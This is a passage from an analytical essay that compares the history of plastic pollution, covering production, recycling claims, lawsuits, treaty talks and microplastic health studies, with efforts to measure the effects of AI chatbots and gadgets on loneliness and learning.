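Geyer and colleagues estimated that the world made 8,300 million tonnes of plastic, including additives, between 1950 and 2015. They combined industry production figures with an estimate of how long each kind of product stays in use, from less than a year for packaging to decades for building materials. Annual polymer output rose from 2 million tonnes in 1950 to 380 million in 2015, an average of 8.4 per cent a year.

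About 2,500 million tonnes were still in use in 2015. The world had produced 6,300 million tonnes of plastic waste, counting recycled plastic again when people threw it away:

| What happened to the waste | Million tonnes | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buried in landfill, dumped or littered | 4,900 | 79% |
| Burned | 800 | 12% |
| Recycled | 600 | 9% |

The first row combines plastic in a sealed landfill with plastic on a beach, which are very different outcomes. Only a small part of each year's plastic waste reaches the sea. Geyer and colleagues cite an estimate of 4 to 12 million tonnes for 2010, or between 1.5 and 4.5 per cent of the roughly 275 million tonnes thrown away worldwide that year. Packaging made up 42 per cent of the non-fibre plastics that entered use in 2015 but 54 per cent of the waste, because people throw most of it away within a year.

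Plastics Europe's *Plastics the Fast Facts 2025* (2025), which has the industry's latest figures, puts world output at 430.9 million tonnes in 2024, up from 370.6 million in 2018. The 2024 total is more than 50 kilograms per person and excludes synthetic fibres for clothing. Plastic recycled from used products made up 9.5 per cent of it. Annual output of this recycled plastic had grown by about 11 million tonnes since 2018, but annual output of new plastic from fossil fuels had still grown by nearly 48 million.

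The share of all plastic made after the Sargasso Sea paper can be worked out from these figures and from Our World in Data's *Cumulative global production of plastics* (2023), which uses the same data as Geyer and colleagues:

- Made from 1950 to the end of 1972: about 330 million tonnes
- Made from 1950 to the end of 2015: about 7,800 million tonnes, excluding additives
- Share made by the end of 1972: 330 ÷ 7,800 = about 4 per cent

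Adding the industry's figures for new fossil-based plastic from 2018 to 2024 brings the total to at least 10,300 million tonnes, even without 2016 and 2017. This lowers the share made by the end of 1972 to about 3 per cent, so the world has made about 97 per cent of its plastic since the warning.

This figure is striking partly because output growing at 8.4 per cent a year doubles in less than nine years, so most of the plastic made by any date is recent. Still, it shows that ignorance cannot be the whole explanation. In the Collingridge dilemma, people learn about a technology's effects when it is already hard to change, but some of the effects of plastic were known when nearly all of the pollution could still have been prevented, and governments did not use that knowledge.

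### Benefits and substitutes

One explanation is that plastic was worth having. It keeps food fresh, makes cars lighter and provides hospitals with cheap sterile equipment. Replacing it can also increase greenhouse-gas emissions. Fanran Meng and colleagues compared plastic with its alternatives and found that emissions from a plastic carrier bag were about 80 per cent lower than those from a paper one.

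Meng's method, life-cycle assessment, adds up a product's effects on the environment from the extraction of raw materials to disposal. The products compared must do the same job. For shopping bags, this means calculating how many times a shopper must use a durable bag for it to do no more damage than the plastic bags it replaces. If making and disposing of the durable bag causes damage A, and one plastic bag causes damage P, the answer is A ÷ P uses.

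The Danish Environmental Protection Agency published a calculation of this kind in 2018. A cotton bag needed 52 uses to match a standard Danish plastic carrier bag on climate alone. To match it on every effect in the study, including water use and damage to the ozone layer, the cotton bag needed 7,100 uses, or more than 19 years of daily shopping. A paper bag needed 43 uses to match the plastic bag on every effect, and few paper bags last that long. But the study found paper no worse than plastic on climate alone. This seems to contradict Meng, probably because the Danish plastic bag was much thicker than the kind Meng compared with paper.

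These studies are good evidence that a simple switch to other materials could have made climate change worse. But they don't show that plastic does little harm overall, because the Danish study left out litter and Meng's team counted only greenhouse gases. Neither accounted for plastic bags remaining in the sea after cotton ones would have rotted.

They also compare products within today's system of shops and factories. In 1972 the alternative to a throwaway plastic bottle was often a glass bottle that customers returned for a deposit and bottlers refilled. Geyer and colleagues attribute some of the growth in plastic packaging to the worldwide move from reusable to single-use containers. Once the refilling plants had closed, the obvious alternative to plastic was single-use glass, which compares badly because it is heavy and takes a lot of energy to make. Part of plastic's advantage today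 therefore comes from having helped displace refillable bottles.

Plastic's benefits explain why no government banned it altogether, but not why factories kept losing pellets to the sea, where they were of no use to anyone.

### Who pays for the waste

Economists call a cost that falls on someone other than the buyer or seller an externality, and the cost of plastic litter is an example. The price of a bottled drink does not include what a city pays to clear the bottle from a storm drain, or the time a fishing crew loses cutting it out of a net. The drinks company and the customer therefore both use more plastic than they would if they had to pay these costs.

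The plastic in a ten-gram water bottle is worth about one cent, so hardly anyone will pick one up to sell the plastic. A refundable deposit gives people more reason to return containers. In 1971 Oregon became the first American state to require one, of five cents, on beer and soft-drink containers. It doubled the deposit in 2017, and the share of containers returned rose from 64 per cent in 2016 to more than 80 per cent in 2018. Much of the drinks and packaging industry opposed such laws elsewhere, and most states never passed one.

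Companies in the same industries also helped pay for Keep America Beautiful, a campaign against litter that began in 1953. Its best-known advertisement, from 1971, used the slogan "People start pollution. People can stop it." This is true of a bottle dropped in the street, but shoppers have no control over what a shop's suppliers use for packaging.

An American court took a similar view in 2026. Baltimore had sued PepsiCo, Coca-Cola and other companies for the cost of clearing up plastic, arguing that the litter was a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right everyone shares. Judge Audrey Carrión ruled that a company selling a lawful product should not be liable because "others are misusing the products in an unlawful manner" (Winters, 2026, *Plastic pollution is putting an old legal doctrine to a new test*). A New York judge had dismissed a similar case against PepsiCo in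 2024.

Carrión's reasoning about the person who throws the bottle is sensible, since it would be strange to make a hardware shop pay for every window broken with its tools. But it leaves Baltimore with a cost that no seller has reason to reduce. If courts will not shift that cost to sellers, legislatures have to do it. A 2022 California law makes producers pay towards recycling and requires a 25 per cent cut in single-use plastic packaging and food ware by 2032. In June 2026, 17 other states and a trade group sued to block it, according to ABC News' *17 states and trade group sue California over plastics packaging law* (2026).

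This explanation fits the pellets better than the other usual ones. A factory has to spend money to stop spills, but if it lets them happen it loses only a little cheap raw material. The explanation also fits how countries behave, since a country that limits its own plastic bears the full cost but shares the benefit of a cleaner ocean with everyone else.

### What the industry knew about recycling

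Recycling seemed to offer a way to keep using plastic without the waste. The usual method, mechanical recycling, is to sort, wash and shred used plastic, then melt it into new pellets. It works fairly well for drinks bottles, of which Americans recycled about 29 per cent in 2018, but badly for most other packaging, because different polymers do not mix and each melting tends to weaken the material. Even when it works, it usually only postpones disposal. Geyer and colleagues found that only a tenth of recycled plastic had been recycled more than once.

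Documents suggest that people in the industry doubted recycling from early on. In 2020 National Public Radio and the television programme *Frontline* reported that a 1973 paper had told executives that sorting plastic was "infeasible", and that a speaker the next year had expressed "serious doubt" that recycling could ever pay. In a 1986 report, the Vinyl Institute, a trade association, said that recycling only delayed an item's disposal. According to notes from a 1994 meeting, Irwin Levowitz, a vice-president at Exxon Chemical, told staff of another trade group that his company was "committed to the activities, but not committed to the results."

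Meanwhile the industry promoted recycling to the public. In 1988 the Society of the Plastics Industry introduced the numbers inside a triangle of arrows on plastic goods. Each number identifies a type of polymer, which helps people sort waste, but the arrows look like the recycling symbol and appear on many items that hardly anyone recycles. Larry Thomas, who once led the society, told National Public Radio that if people thought recycling was working, they would worry less about the environment.

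Some of these documents are stronger evidence than others. The doubts from 1973 and 1974 concerned the costs and machines of the time, and a company can reasonably invest in something it expects to be difficult. Levowitz's remark is more damaging because it concerns what Exxon intended. Many of the documents became widely known through *The Fraud of Plastic Recycling* (2024), a report from the Center for Climate Integrity, which supports lawsuits against oil companies. The center chose them to make a case, so they may not be typical of what the industry thought.

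California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued ExxonMobil in September 2024. According to Courthouse News' *ExxonMobil fights to send California pollution deception lawsuit back to federal court*, the suit claims that for 50 years the company promoted recycling as a solution while knowing that most plastic could not be recycled, and that this led people to buy more single-use plastic than they otherwise would have. Exxon is the world's largest producer of the polymers used in single-use plastic.

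Exxon denies deceiving anyone. It says it was following governments' lead in promoting recycling, according to Daily Journal's *ExxonMobil faces dual legal battles claiming plastics deception* (2025). This is partly right, since cities and states ran recycling programmes and told residents to use them. But it doesn't answer the allegation, which is about what the company itself knew. Exxon also blames California's recycling system for the low recycling rate.

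Its most ambitious defence is "advanced recycling", which uses heat to break plastic down into simpler chemicals that can become fuel or new plastic. Floodlight's *ExxonMobil sues, doubling down on advanced plastics recycling* reports that the company committed $200 million to expand its plant at Baytown, Texas, to handle 500 million tons of plastic. The tonnage must be a slip, because the world makes less than that in a year, and Exxon's own figure was nearly 500 million pounds. Exxon made 31.9 billion pounds of plastic in 2023, so the expanded operation could process about 1.6 per cent as much plastic as the company makes. California alleges that most of the output is fuel. Three other advanced recycling plants closed in 2024.

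The court cases are moving slowly. On 18 May 2026, California and Exxon were still arguing before a federal appeals court about whether the state's case belonged in state or federal court (Bloomberg Law, *California, Exxon Square Off Over Plastic Pollution Case's Venue*, 2026). Exxon argued that plastic in navigable water is a matter for federal maritime law. One judge, Daniel Collins, was sceptical because California does not accuse Exxon of dumping the plastic there itself.

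The Sierra Club and three other environmental groups have a parallel case against Exxon. Bloomberg Government's *Exxon Must Defend Sierra Club’s California Nuisance Lawsuit* (2025) reports that in September 2025 a federal judge allowed their public nuisance claim to go ahead because they had adequately alleged that Exxon foresaw the harm. He found their unfair competition claim inadequate but let them amend it. The groups did not have to prove their allegation at that stage and have yet to do so.

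Exxon also sued Bonta for defamation in Texas, partly over a campaign email that said "Exxon Mobil knew, and Exxon Mobil lied." In February 2026, a federal judge allowed the case to proceed but dismissed the claims against environmental groups (Hair, 2026, *Exxon can sue California’s AG for defamation over recycling comments, judge rules*). Bonta is appealing.

In March Exxon subpoenaed Judith Weis, a retired marine biologist, for years of data, drafts and text messages about microplastics and health. Weis has written seven reviews of research on the subject but has done no experiments on it herself. Sanders (2026), in *Exxon targets scientists with subpoenas in response to a plastics lawsuit*, reports that she is one of several subpoenaed scientists who have no part in the litigation. The article appeared in an outlet run by the Center for Climate Integrity, so it is written from the side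 opposed to Exxon. Scientists who expect such demands may choose to study something else, even though a defendant is entitled to seek evidence.

Even if California proves everything it alleges, the promotion of recycling can explain only part of the delay. The big campaigns began in the late 1980s, after Suffolk County in New York had voted to ban some plastic packaging and other places were considering the same. By then governments had ignored the ocean findings for about 15 years. The campaigns may have weakened the bans that people were proposing. There is also some evidence that recycling increases consumption. Jesse Catlin and Yitong Wang reported in 2013 that people testing scissors cut up more paper when there was a recycling bin in the room. California would have to show whether recycling also makes people use more plastic bottles, and how many more.

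### The treaty talks since Geneva

Countries began negotiating a treaty on plastic pollution in 2022 and gave themselves two years. The session in Geneva in August 2025 ended without an agreement. Julio Cordano, a Chilean diplomat, became chair in February 2026 and called delegates to an informal meeting in Nairobi that summer, according to D. (2026), in *Traité plastique*.

The main dispute is whether the treaty should limit how much plastic the world makes. About 100 countries want the treaty to address growing production, and the European Union says it cannot accept one that covers only waste. The United States, Saudi Arabia and other oil producers oppose any limit. They can hold up an agreement because the negotiators have so far worked by consensus.

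Cordano has written an "aid to negotiations" with alternative wordings for each article. Campaigners had already complained that an August version diluted key measures, according to SEJ's *One Year On And The Global Plastics Treaty 'Is Going Backwards'* (2026). KSL's *Plastics treaty chair seeks common ground as countries divided over plastic-production limits*, an Associated Press report from 5 December 2026, describes a new article on the treaty's scope, with optional wording that would exclude either the production of new plastic or just the amount produced. Environmental groups call this a gift to the industry. Cordano replies that everyone has to be able to accept the final text, and delegates can still remove the wording.

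The guide also states that the treaty would not regulate "hydrocarbons and their derivatives". Nearly all plastic comes from oil and gas, so a literal reading could exclude the treaty's whole subject. Cordano says that plastic products do not count as derivatives in this sense. A future dispute could easily depend on that definition.

The industry's trade group in the United States wants a treaty about waste and says that production caps could raise costs. They probably would, since a cap works by making plastic scarcer. But waste management probably would not be enough, because production of new plastic has recently grown by more than four times as many tonnes as production of recycled plastic. Delegates meet again to discuss the guide in the week after the report, and formal negotiations resume in Nairobi in March 2027. CNA's *Plastic treaty talks chair sees deal possible in March* (2026),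 published in October, reports that Cordano was hopeful of a deal there.

### The ban on microbeads

The United States dealt much faster with microbeads, the tiny plastic balls that cosmetics companies put into face scrubs and toothpaste as an abrasive. They go down the drain after a single use, and some pass through sewage works into rivers. In 2012 a team led by Marcus Eriksen towed nets through three of the Great Lakes and found an average of about 43,000 plastic particles per square kilometre, many of which resembled the beads in face scrubs. That was twelve times the average Carpenter and Smith had found in the Sargasso Sea.

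The team published its survey in 2013. Illinois passed the first state ban in 2014, and Congress passed the Microbead-Free Waters Act in December 2015. The Act banned the manufacture of rinse-off cosmetics containing microbeads from July 2017 and their sale from July 2018, five years after the survey came out. Pellets, by contrast, were still escaping from factories more than fifty years after the first report.

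The obstacles to regulating other plastics were minor for the plastic beads in skin scrubs. Salt and ground nutshells scrub skin well enough, and several large companies had already promised to stop using the beads. The pollution still affected other people, but the companies could replace the beads cheaply. Nobody could claim that beads washed into a sewer would be recycled. State laws also differed on whether to allow "biodegradable" plastic beads, so manufacturers preferred a single national rule, as the makers of shoe-fitting fluoroscopes had. Congress acted without proof that the beads had made anyone ill.

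The microbead ban eliminated the products it covered, but it had little effect on the total amount of plastic in the water because it did not cover leave-on make-up, detergents or any larger source. In 2017 Julien Boucher and Damien Friot estimated for the International Union for Conservation of Nature that personal care products supplied only 2 per cent of the microplastics that enter the ocean as small particles, while washing synthetic clothes supplied 35 per cent and tyre wear 28 per cent. Ground nutshells could replace microbeads cheaply, but synthetic clothes and tyres have no substitute as cheap. Few people depend on AI pendants yet, so removing a harmful feature from them would probably be more like banning microbeads than replacing the world's tyres.

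## How harm is measured when almost everyone is exposed

Congress banned microbeads without proof that they had made anyone ill. Such proof is very hard to get for plastic in general, because researchers have no unexposed people to study. "There are no control groups," Matthew Campen, a toxicologist who measures plastic in human organs, said in CleanTechnica's *I've Got Microplastics On My Brain* (2025). "Everyone is exposed." Researchers studying AI can still form control groups, because plenty of people do not use it and some of those who do can be paid to stop for a while.

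### What decades without an epidemic can rule out

Some people think mass exposure is good evidence of safety. They argue that billions of people have eaten from plastic packaging for decades, and that a serious poison would have caused an obvious epidemic, as smoking did. A similar argument about mobile phones has held up well. Almost everyone began using one within about 20 years, and brain cancer rates stayed about the same.

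The argument is sound for large effects. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million people would normally develop a certain disease. If everyone used a product that multiplied the risk by 15, as smoking roughly does for lung cancer, there would be 150,000 cases instead of 10,000, and doctors would notice. If the product raised the risk by only 5 per cent, the result would be:

- Cases without the product: 1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000
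- Cases with the product: 10,000 × 1.05 = 10,500
- Extra cases: 500

Chance alone would rarely change the total by more than about 200, so the extra 500 would stand out if anyone knew that the normal figure was exactly 10,000. But nobody knows it that precisely, because an ageing population, a better scanner or a new definition of the disease can easily change the count by more than 5 per cent.

A comparison group avoids this problem because its members also age and are scanned by the same machines. But researchers need about 640,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a risk of 1.05 per cent from one of 1 per cent.

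Smoking was easier to study because many people did not smoke. Leaded petrol is a closer match for plastic because nearly everyone breathed in the lead for half a century. There was no visible epidemic, since a slightly lower test score does not look like a disease. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues measured the lead in the baby teeth of schoolchildren in two Massachusetts towns. They had no unexposed children, so they compared the children with the most lead with those with the least, and found a gap of more than four IQ points.

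Radium was at the other extreme, because it caused a rare disease in a small, heavily exposed group. Bone sarcoma affects roughly one person in 100,000 a year. Rowland's 2,383 people would normally have had about one case over fifty years, but they had 64. If radium clocks had instead made heart attacks 5 per cent more common among their owners, probably nobody would know it still.

Widespread use of AI is not yet much evidence that it is safe. ChatGPT came out at the end of 2022, so even among its earliest users, any latent harm has had only four years to develop.

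### Plastic in arteries

To link plastic to illness when everyone is exposed, researchers have to compare people who have more of it in their bodies with people who have less, because finding plastic in an organ does not show that it does harm.

Marfella, Prattichizzo and colleagues (2024), in *Microplastics and Nanoplastics in Atheromas and Cardiovascular Events*, tested for plastic in plaque, a fatty deposit, that surgeons had removed from the neck arteries of Italian patients. They followed 257 of the patients for an average of 34 months. They found polyethylene in the plaque of 150 of them, or 58 per cent. Of those 150, 30 had a heart attack or stroke or died, compared with 8 of the other 107.

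After adjusting for differences such as age and diabetes, the team calculated a hazard ratio of 4.53, which means that at any given time, patients with plastic in their plaque were having these events at about four and a half times the rate of the others. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 38 events, and the plausible range runs from 2 to just over 10.

The main difficulty is confounding, where some other factor affects both the exposure and the illness. A person who lives on packaged food may swallow more plastic and more salt. Researchers can adjust only for factors they have measured, and this study had no good record of what patients ate or how poor they were. Badly diseased plaque may also trap more particles, in which case the disease would be causing the plastic to build up. *Microplastics and Nanoplastics in the Human Diet*, a review from August 2026, also concludes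 that the association does not demonstrate a cause.

Newer studies have similar results but also similar weaknesses. *Micro- and Nanoplastics as Emerging Cardiovascular Risk Factors*, a systematic review from July 2026, cites one study that found more plastic in the blood of patients with acute heart disease than in that of other people, and the most in those who had had a heart attack. Another found that among heart attack patients, the odds of further trouble rose by 37 per cent for every ten-unit rise in PVC, a common plastic. A risk that rises with the amount is better evidence than a difference between two groups. But hospitals use PVC for drips and tubing, so the sickest patients may have more plastic in their blood because of their treatment.

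### Plastic in the brain

In *Bioaccumulation of microplastics in decedent human brains* (2025), Nihart, Garcia and colleagues studied tissue from autopsies in New Mexico. They dissolved the tissue in potassium hydroxide, which leaves most plastics intact, and separated out the remaining solids in a centrifuge. They then heated the solids until the long molecules broke apart, and used the fragments to identify the plastics and measure how much of each was present.

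Brains from 2024 contained a median of 4,917 micrograms of plastic per gram of tissue, 47 per cent more than brains from 2016. That is about 0.5 per cent by weight, or about seven grams in a whole brain. Headlines described it as a plastic spoon in everyone's head. Livers and kidneys contained less than a tenth as much. Twelve brains from people with dementia had a median of 26,076 micrograms per gram, more than five times the median for the other 2024 brains.

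The team did not claim that plastic causes dementia. Dementia shrinks the brain, weakens the barrier that keeps particles in the blood out of the brain, and hinders the removal of waste, so dementia itself could raise the level of plastic. A finding that received less attention was that older people had no more plastic in their brains than younger ones, so plastic does not seem to build up over a lifetime as radium does in bone. The team suggests that the brain may come to clear plastic as fast as it enters, in which case levels would fall when exposure fell.

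Monikh, Materić and colleagues (2025), in *Matters arising*, doubt that much of the material was plastic. Fat contains long chains of carbon atoms, as polyethylene does, and breaks into similar fragments when heated. The brain is much fattier than the liver or kidneys, and the potassium hydroxide left more of its tissue undissolved. On this view, the laboratory mistook leftover fat for polyethylene, which made up three-quarters of the supposed plastic in the brain.

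They also criticise the team for not running blank samples through the whole procedure to measure contamination from the laboratory. Contamination could have come from the plastic buckets in which staff kept the brains or the polyethylene boards on which they cut them up, according to *Microplastics in the brain* by Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR).

Campen, West and colleagues (2025) published a reply to the criticism in *Nature Medicine* that December. The original paper already contained good evidence against contamination from storage containers. The 2016 samples had spent at least seven years in plastic containers and the 2024 samples only a few months, yet the 2024 samples contained more plastic. Nihart and colleagues had also tested their chemicals for plastic, and a second laboratory obtained similar results from five of the brains. But those results are only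 weak evidence that fat wasn't mistaken for plastic, because the second laboratory used the same method and could have made the same mistake.

Their defence against the fat objection is less convincing. They argue that the amount of solid material left in each organ was proportional to the plastic they measured. Their own figures allow a check:

- Brain: 500 milligrams of tissue left about 41 milligrams of solids, including about 2.5 milligrams of reported plastic, or 6 per cent
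- Liver: 500 milligrams of tissue left about 3 milligrams of solids, including about 0.2 milligrams of reported plastic, or 7 per cent

The reported plastic therefore made up less than a tenth of the solids in both organs. If the method mistook a fixed share of leftover tissue for plastic, it would produce these results. Real plastic could produce them too, but only by coincidence.

Some of the critics' arguments are weak. They suggest that the 47 per cent increase since 2016 may reflect rising obesity, which adds fat to the brain and liver but not the kidneys. But the share of American adults with obesity was about 40 per cent at both ends of that period, so it can hardly explain the increase. They also calculate that each gram of brain would have to hold more than a quadrillion flakes of polyethylene, which they consider implausible. But the flakes are so tiny that together they would fill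 less than 1 per cent of the tissue.

Their manuscript concluded that the results had no "quantitative or qualitative value". The abstract of the published version, *Challenges in studying microplastics in human brain*, says more cautiously that the problems "may affect the reliability of the reported concentrations". BfR, whose position is between those of the two teams, considers the amounts implausibly high but accepts initial evidence of some plastic in the brain. It also points out that the brains of people with dementia cannot contain many times more fat than other brains.

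Work published in 2026 has not settled the dispute. *The human microplastic burden and brain health*, published in May, treats the plastic spoon estimate as an established measurement but also lists reliable measurement as a remaining challenge. In an August interview with Strachan (2026), Monikh was still disputing the brain findings.

The most useful new evidence may come from spinal fluid, which contains very little fat. *Nuclear and Mitochondrial Epigenetic Mechanisms Underlying Neurodegeneration and Gut–Brain Axis Dysregulation*, a review from January, describes a study that found more polyethylene and PVC in the spinal fluid of living Alzheimer's patients than in that of healthy people. Higher polyethylene levels also predicted faster mental decline over the next year. Fat is a poor explanation for this result, but a leaky barrier between blood and brain is still a good one, because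 it could let in more plastic and also be a sign of more advanced disease.

The study of arteries may also have mistaken fat for polyethylene, because Marfella's team used the same heating method and plaque is fatty. Fatty plaque is more likely to rupture and cause a stroke, so some of the apparent danger of polyethylene could be the danger of fatty plaque. Fat cannot explain the whole finding, though, because some of the particles contained chlorine, which is found in PVC but not in fat.

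When almost everyone is exposed, disease rates across the population can put some limit on how large the harm could be. Frank Wolters and colleagues reported in 2020 that new cases of dementia at a given age had been falling by about 13 per cent a decade in Europe and North America. Plastic production was rising quickly at the same time, so plastic is unlikely to be a leading cause of dementia, though better education and better treatment of blood pressure could easily hide a smaller effect. Lynch, one of Monikh's co-authors, warns in *When it comes to microplastics and human health* that exaggerated claims can help vested interests dismiss valid concerns.

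### Trials of chatbots and loneliness

Researchers who study AI can randomly assign people to use a product or not. In a large enough trial, this makes the groups alike on average, even in ways nobody has measured. If the groups later differ by more than chance would explain, the product is probably the cause.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest such trials. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to have conversations that were personal, impersonal or on any subject the person liked.

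On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely, but they also socialised slightly less with other people. Nobody in the trial went without a chatbot, so neither change can be credited to ChatGPT. The researchers mention holidays and the time of year as other possible causes. Answering questions may also have an effect. In a week-long experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell both among people who talked to a chatbot and in the control group.

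The differences between voice and text were only a few hundredths of a point on a four-point scale. More worryingly, the people who used ChatGPT most were lonelier at the end, socialised less and depended on it more. But participants chose how long to talk, so usage was not randomised. The team adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, but that would not account for someone whose relationship ended in the second week and who then talked to ChatGPT every evening.

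*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) does include people who did not use AI. The researchers assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games for ten minutes a day. After three weeks, they found no significant effect on people's social lives, but with about 90 people in each group, they could easily have missed a small effect.

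A larger trial did the opposite and asked people to stop using AI assistants. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for two weeks and the rest for one day, and blocked more than thirty assistants to enforce this. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and met more people face to face. Both groups worked about the same number of hours, and the two-week group's general well-being did not change.

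Most participants had been using ChatGPT for practical tasks, so the result is not mainly about AI friends. About 8 per cent of those who stopped using it for two weeks said they turned to friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. A gadget that answers every small question might reduce these conversations further, but nobody in the trial used one.

The drop in loneliness was a tenth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely people's scores are spread. A drop of this size would move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. That is a small change for one person, but if a whole population changed by this much, the share of people as lonely as today's loneliest tenth would fall from 10 per cent to about 8.4, or 16,000 fewer people in every million. Researchers could probably never identify the cause from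 population statistics, but a trial of 625 people can give a first indication of it.

The trial gives only a first indication, because participants knew which group they were in, and people who give up ChatGPT may expect to feel better. It also excluded anyone unwilling to stop using ChatGPT for $40 a week, and these may have been the people most attached to it. The groups still differed in loneliness two weeks after the trial, but by then 34 per cent of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 24 per cent of the two-week group.

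Trials of this kind also cannot measure how other people's use of AI affects the participants. The people who stopped were still living among friends and colleagues who used AI. If most people get into the habit of asking an assistant, someone who gives it up may find fewer people to talk to. Comparing that person with a user would then understate what AI had done to both of them.

### Why lonely people and AI friends go together

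Surveys cover far more people than trials do. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion, and 68 per cent had asked it for advice. Those who used AI as a friend were lonelier than those who did not.

A correlation between AI use and loneliness would not show that AI makes people lonely, just as people who walk with a stick fall more often, but not because of the stick. Young people may turn to AI because they are lonely, or AI may make them lonelier by taking up time they would otherwise spend with friends. Something else could also cause both. Gallup found, for instance, that young people with no trusted adult outside the family were much more likely to have no friendships of any kind, and such isolation could lead to both loneliness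 and the use of an AI companion.

Gallup's researchers say their findings cannot distinguish between these explanations. Surveying everyone once cannot show whether loneliness or AI companion use came first, and adding another 16,000 people would only measure the same association more precisely. Surveying the same people again a year later would help show whether those who took up an AI companion had already been lonely.

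The survey is better evidence about how many people might be affected. Two-thirds of respondents had not tried AI companionship, so it has not become universal. About 93 per cent had at least one strong in-person friendship, so AI probably has not replaced friends for most young people.

### Trials of learning and skill

Trials of learning have produced larger effects, in both directions. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, brings many of them together. The important measurement is how well people do later without AI, since almost anyone can do better while it is helping:

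| People tested | Help from AI | Later result without AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 school pupils learning mathematics | Ordinary chatbot | 17% lower exam scores than pupils without AI |
| Pupils in the same trial | Hints instead of answers | No detectable difference |
| Software engineers learning a new tool | Ordinary assistant | 17% lower quiz scores |
| 120 people studying for a surprise test | Unrestricted chatbot | 11 percentage points lower after 45 days |
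| 211 people taking supervised tests | Ordinary assistant | Higher scores, with most of the gain left after a week |

In the mathematics trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, pupils with the ordinary chatbot did 48 per cent better on practice problems than pupils without a chatbot, but worse in the exam. A teacher who saw only the practice work would have thought the chatbot was a success. The version that gave hints used the same AI model and raised practice scores by 127 per cent, without a detectable loss in the exam.

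Two pupils can spend the same hour with the same model and learn very different amounts, depending on how much of the thinking they do themselves. In the trial with 211 people, those who asked the assistant to explain ideas gained most, while those who had it write text for them lost their gains when they could no longer use it. But participants chose how to use the assistant, so the better students may simply have been the ones who asked for explanations.

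*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has a similar limitation. People who asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 puzzles a minute without help, compared with 3.86 for people who had not asked. The help may have slowed their learning, but weaker solvers may also have been more likely to ask.

Fan concludes that the evidence does not support a claim about the whole population in either direction. The trials that measure learning are small, and the companies' records of millions of conversations do not show what the users learned.

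### The four steps of 1983

American regulators had a similar problem with chemicals in the 1970s. Laboratories could detect them at a few parts per billion, but nobody knew what such small amounts did to people. As Miranda Bogen recounts in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, government agencies produced very different estimates of risk from the same studies. In 1983 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, proposed a common procedure for making these estimates.

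The committee distinguished between assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it. If the same people do both, they may adjust the science to suit the policy, or present a political choice as a scientific result. Bogen sees this danger in AI, where a developer often chooses the tests used to decide whether its own model is fit for release.

The campaigner Ralph Nader thought the whole approach was too complicated, and that the search for better numbers could become a permanent excuse for delay. The history of plastic gives him some support. But the procedure at least makes it clear which part of the evidence is missing. It has four steps, and AI researchers can carry out some of them much better than others:

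1. *Hazard identification* means finding out whether something can cause a particular harm. Trials can do this for effects that appear within weeks, such as worse exam results. They have not done it for slower effects. The longest wait in the trials above was 45 days, whereas radium dial painters could feel well for years. These trials also tested chatbots, and a talking toy may affect a four-year-old quite differently.
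2. *Dose-response assessment*, the step still in dispute for low doses of radiation, has barely begun for AI. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people chose their own dose. Zhao and colleagues found that giving up AI helped long-standing users most, while the number of minutes a day made no difference. Researchers could assign people to 10, 30 or 60 minutes a day, but they would also have to vary what the AI does.
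3. *Exposure assessment* means finding out who is exposed and to how much. This is very hard for microplastics, because laboratories cannot agree on how much of what they measure is plastic. It should be much easier for AI gadgets that send conversations to a company's computers. The obstacle is access, since the company controls the records. Zhao and colleagues got round this by asking participants to share their own ChatGPT histories.
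4. *Risk characterisation* means combining the other steps to estimate how many people will be harmed and how badly. Nobody can do this yet for AI gadgets. Fan proposes asking users for permission to link their records to later tests of what they can do unaided, which would show both exposure and effect in the same people.

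## Whether AI gadgets can be withdrawn, and what they leave behind

AI gadgets are easier to withdraw than plastic bags or radium paint. The company behind a talking toy can change or switch off the toy's software in every home at once. Shops can also stop selling the toys quickly. In December 2026, Amazon was removing most AI toys from sale nine days after campaigners asked it to. But habits, machine-written text and recordings of children can outlast the product.

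### The market in late 2026

Smart glasses are the best-selling AI gadgets. EssilorLuxottica, which makes Meta's, said it sold more than seven million pairs in 2025. Pins and pendants have sold far fewer. Humane sold about 10,000 of its AI Pins, a $699 badge that answered questions and projected text onto the wearer's palm. Friend, a $129 pendant that listens to its owner's day and comments by text message, had sold about 3,000 by the autumn of 2025, when its maker spent more than $1 million on advertisements in the New York subway. OpenAI's device is not on sale yet.

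AI toys have sold better than pendants but are still a small part of the toy trade. Miko, an Indian company that makes a wheeled robot with a face on a screen, says it has sold more than 700,000 of them. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025), from the American consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, reports that China has over 1,500 AI toy companies and that Americans buy about 3 billion toys and games of all kinds each year. In November 2026, campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, priced from $29 to $499, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

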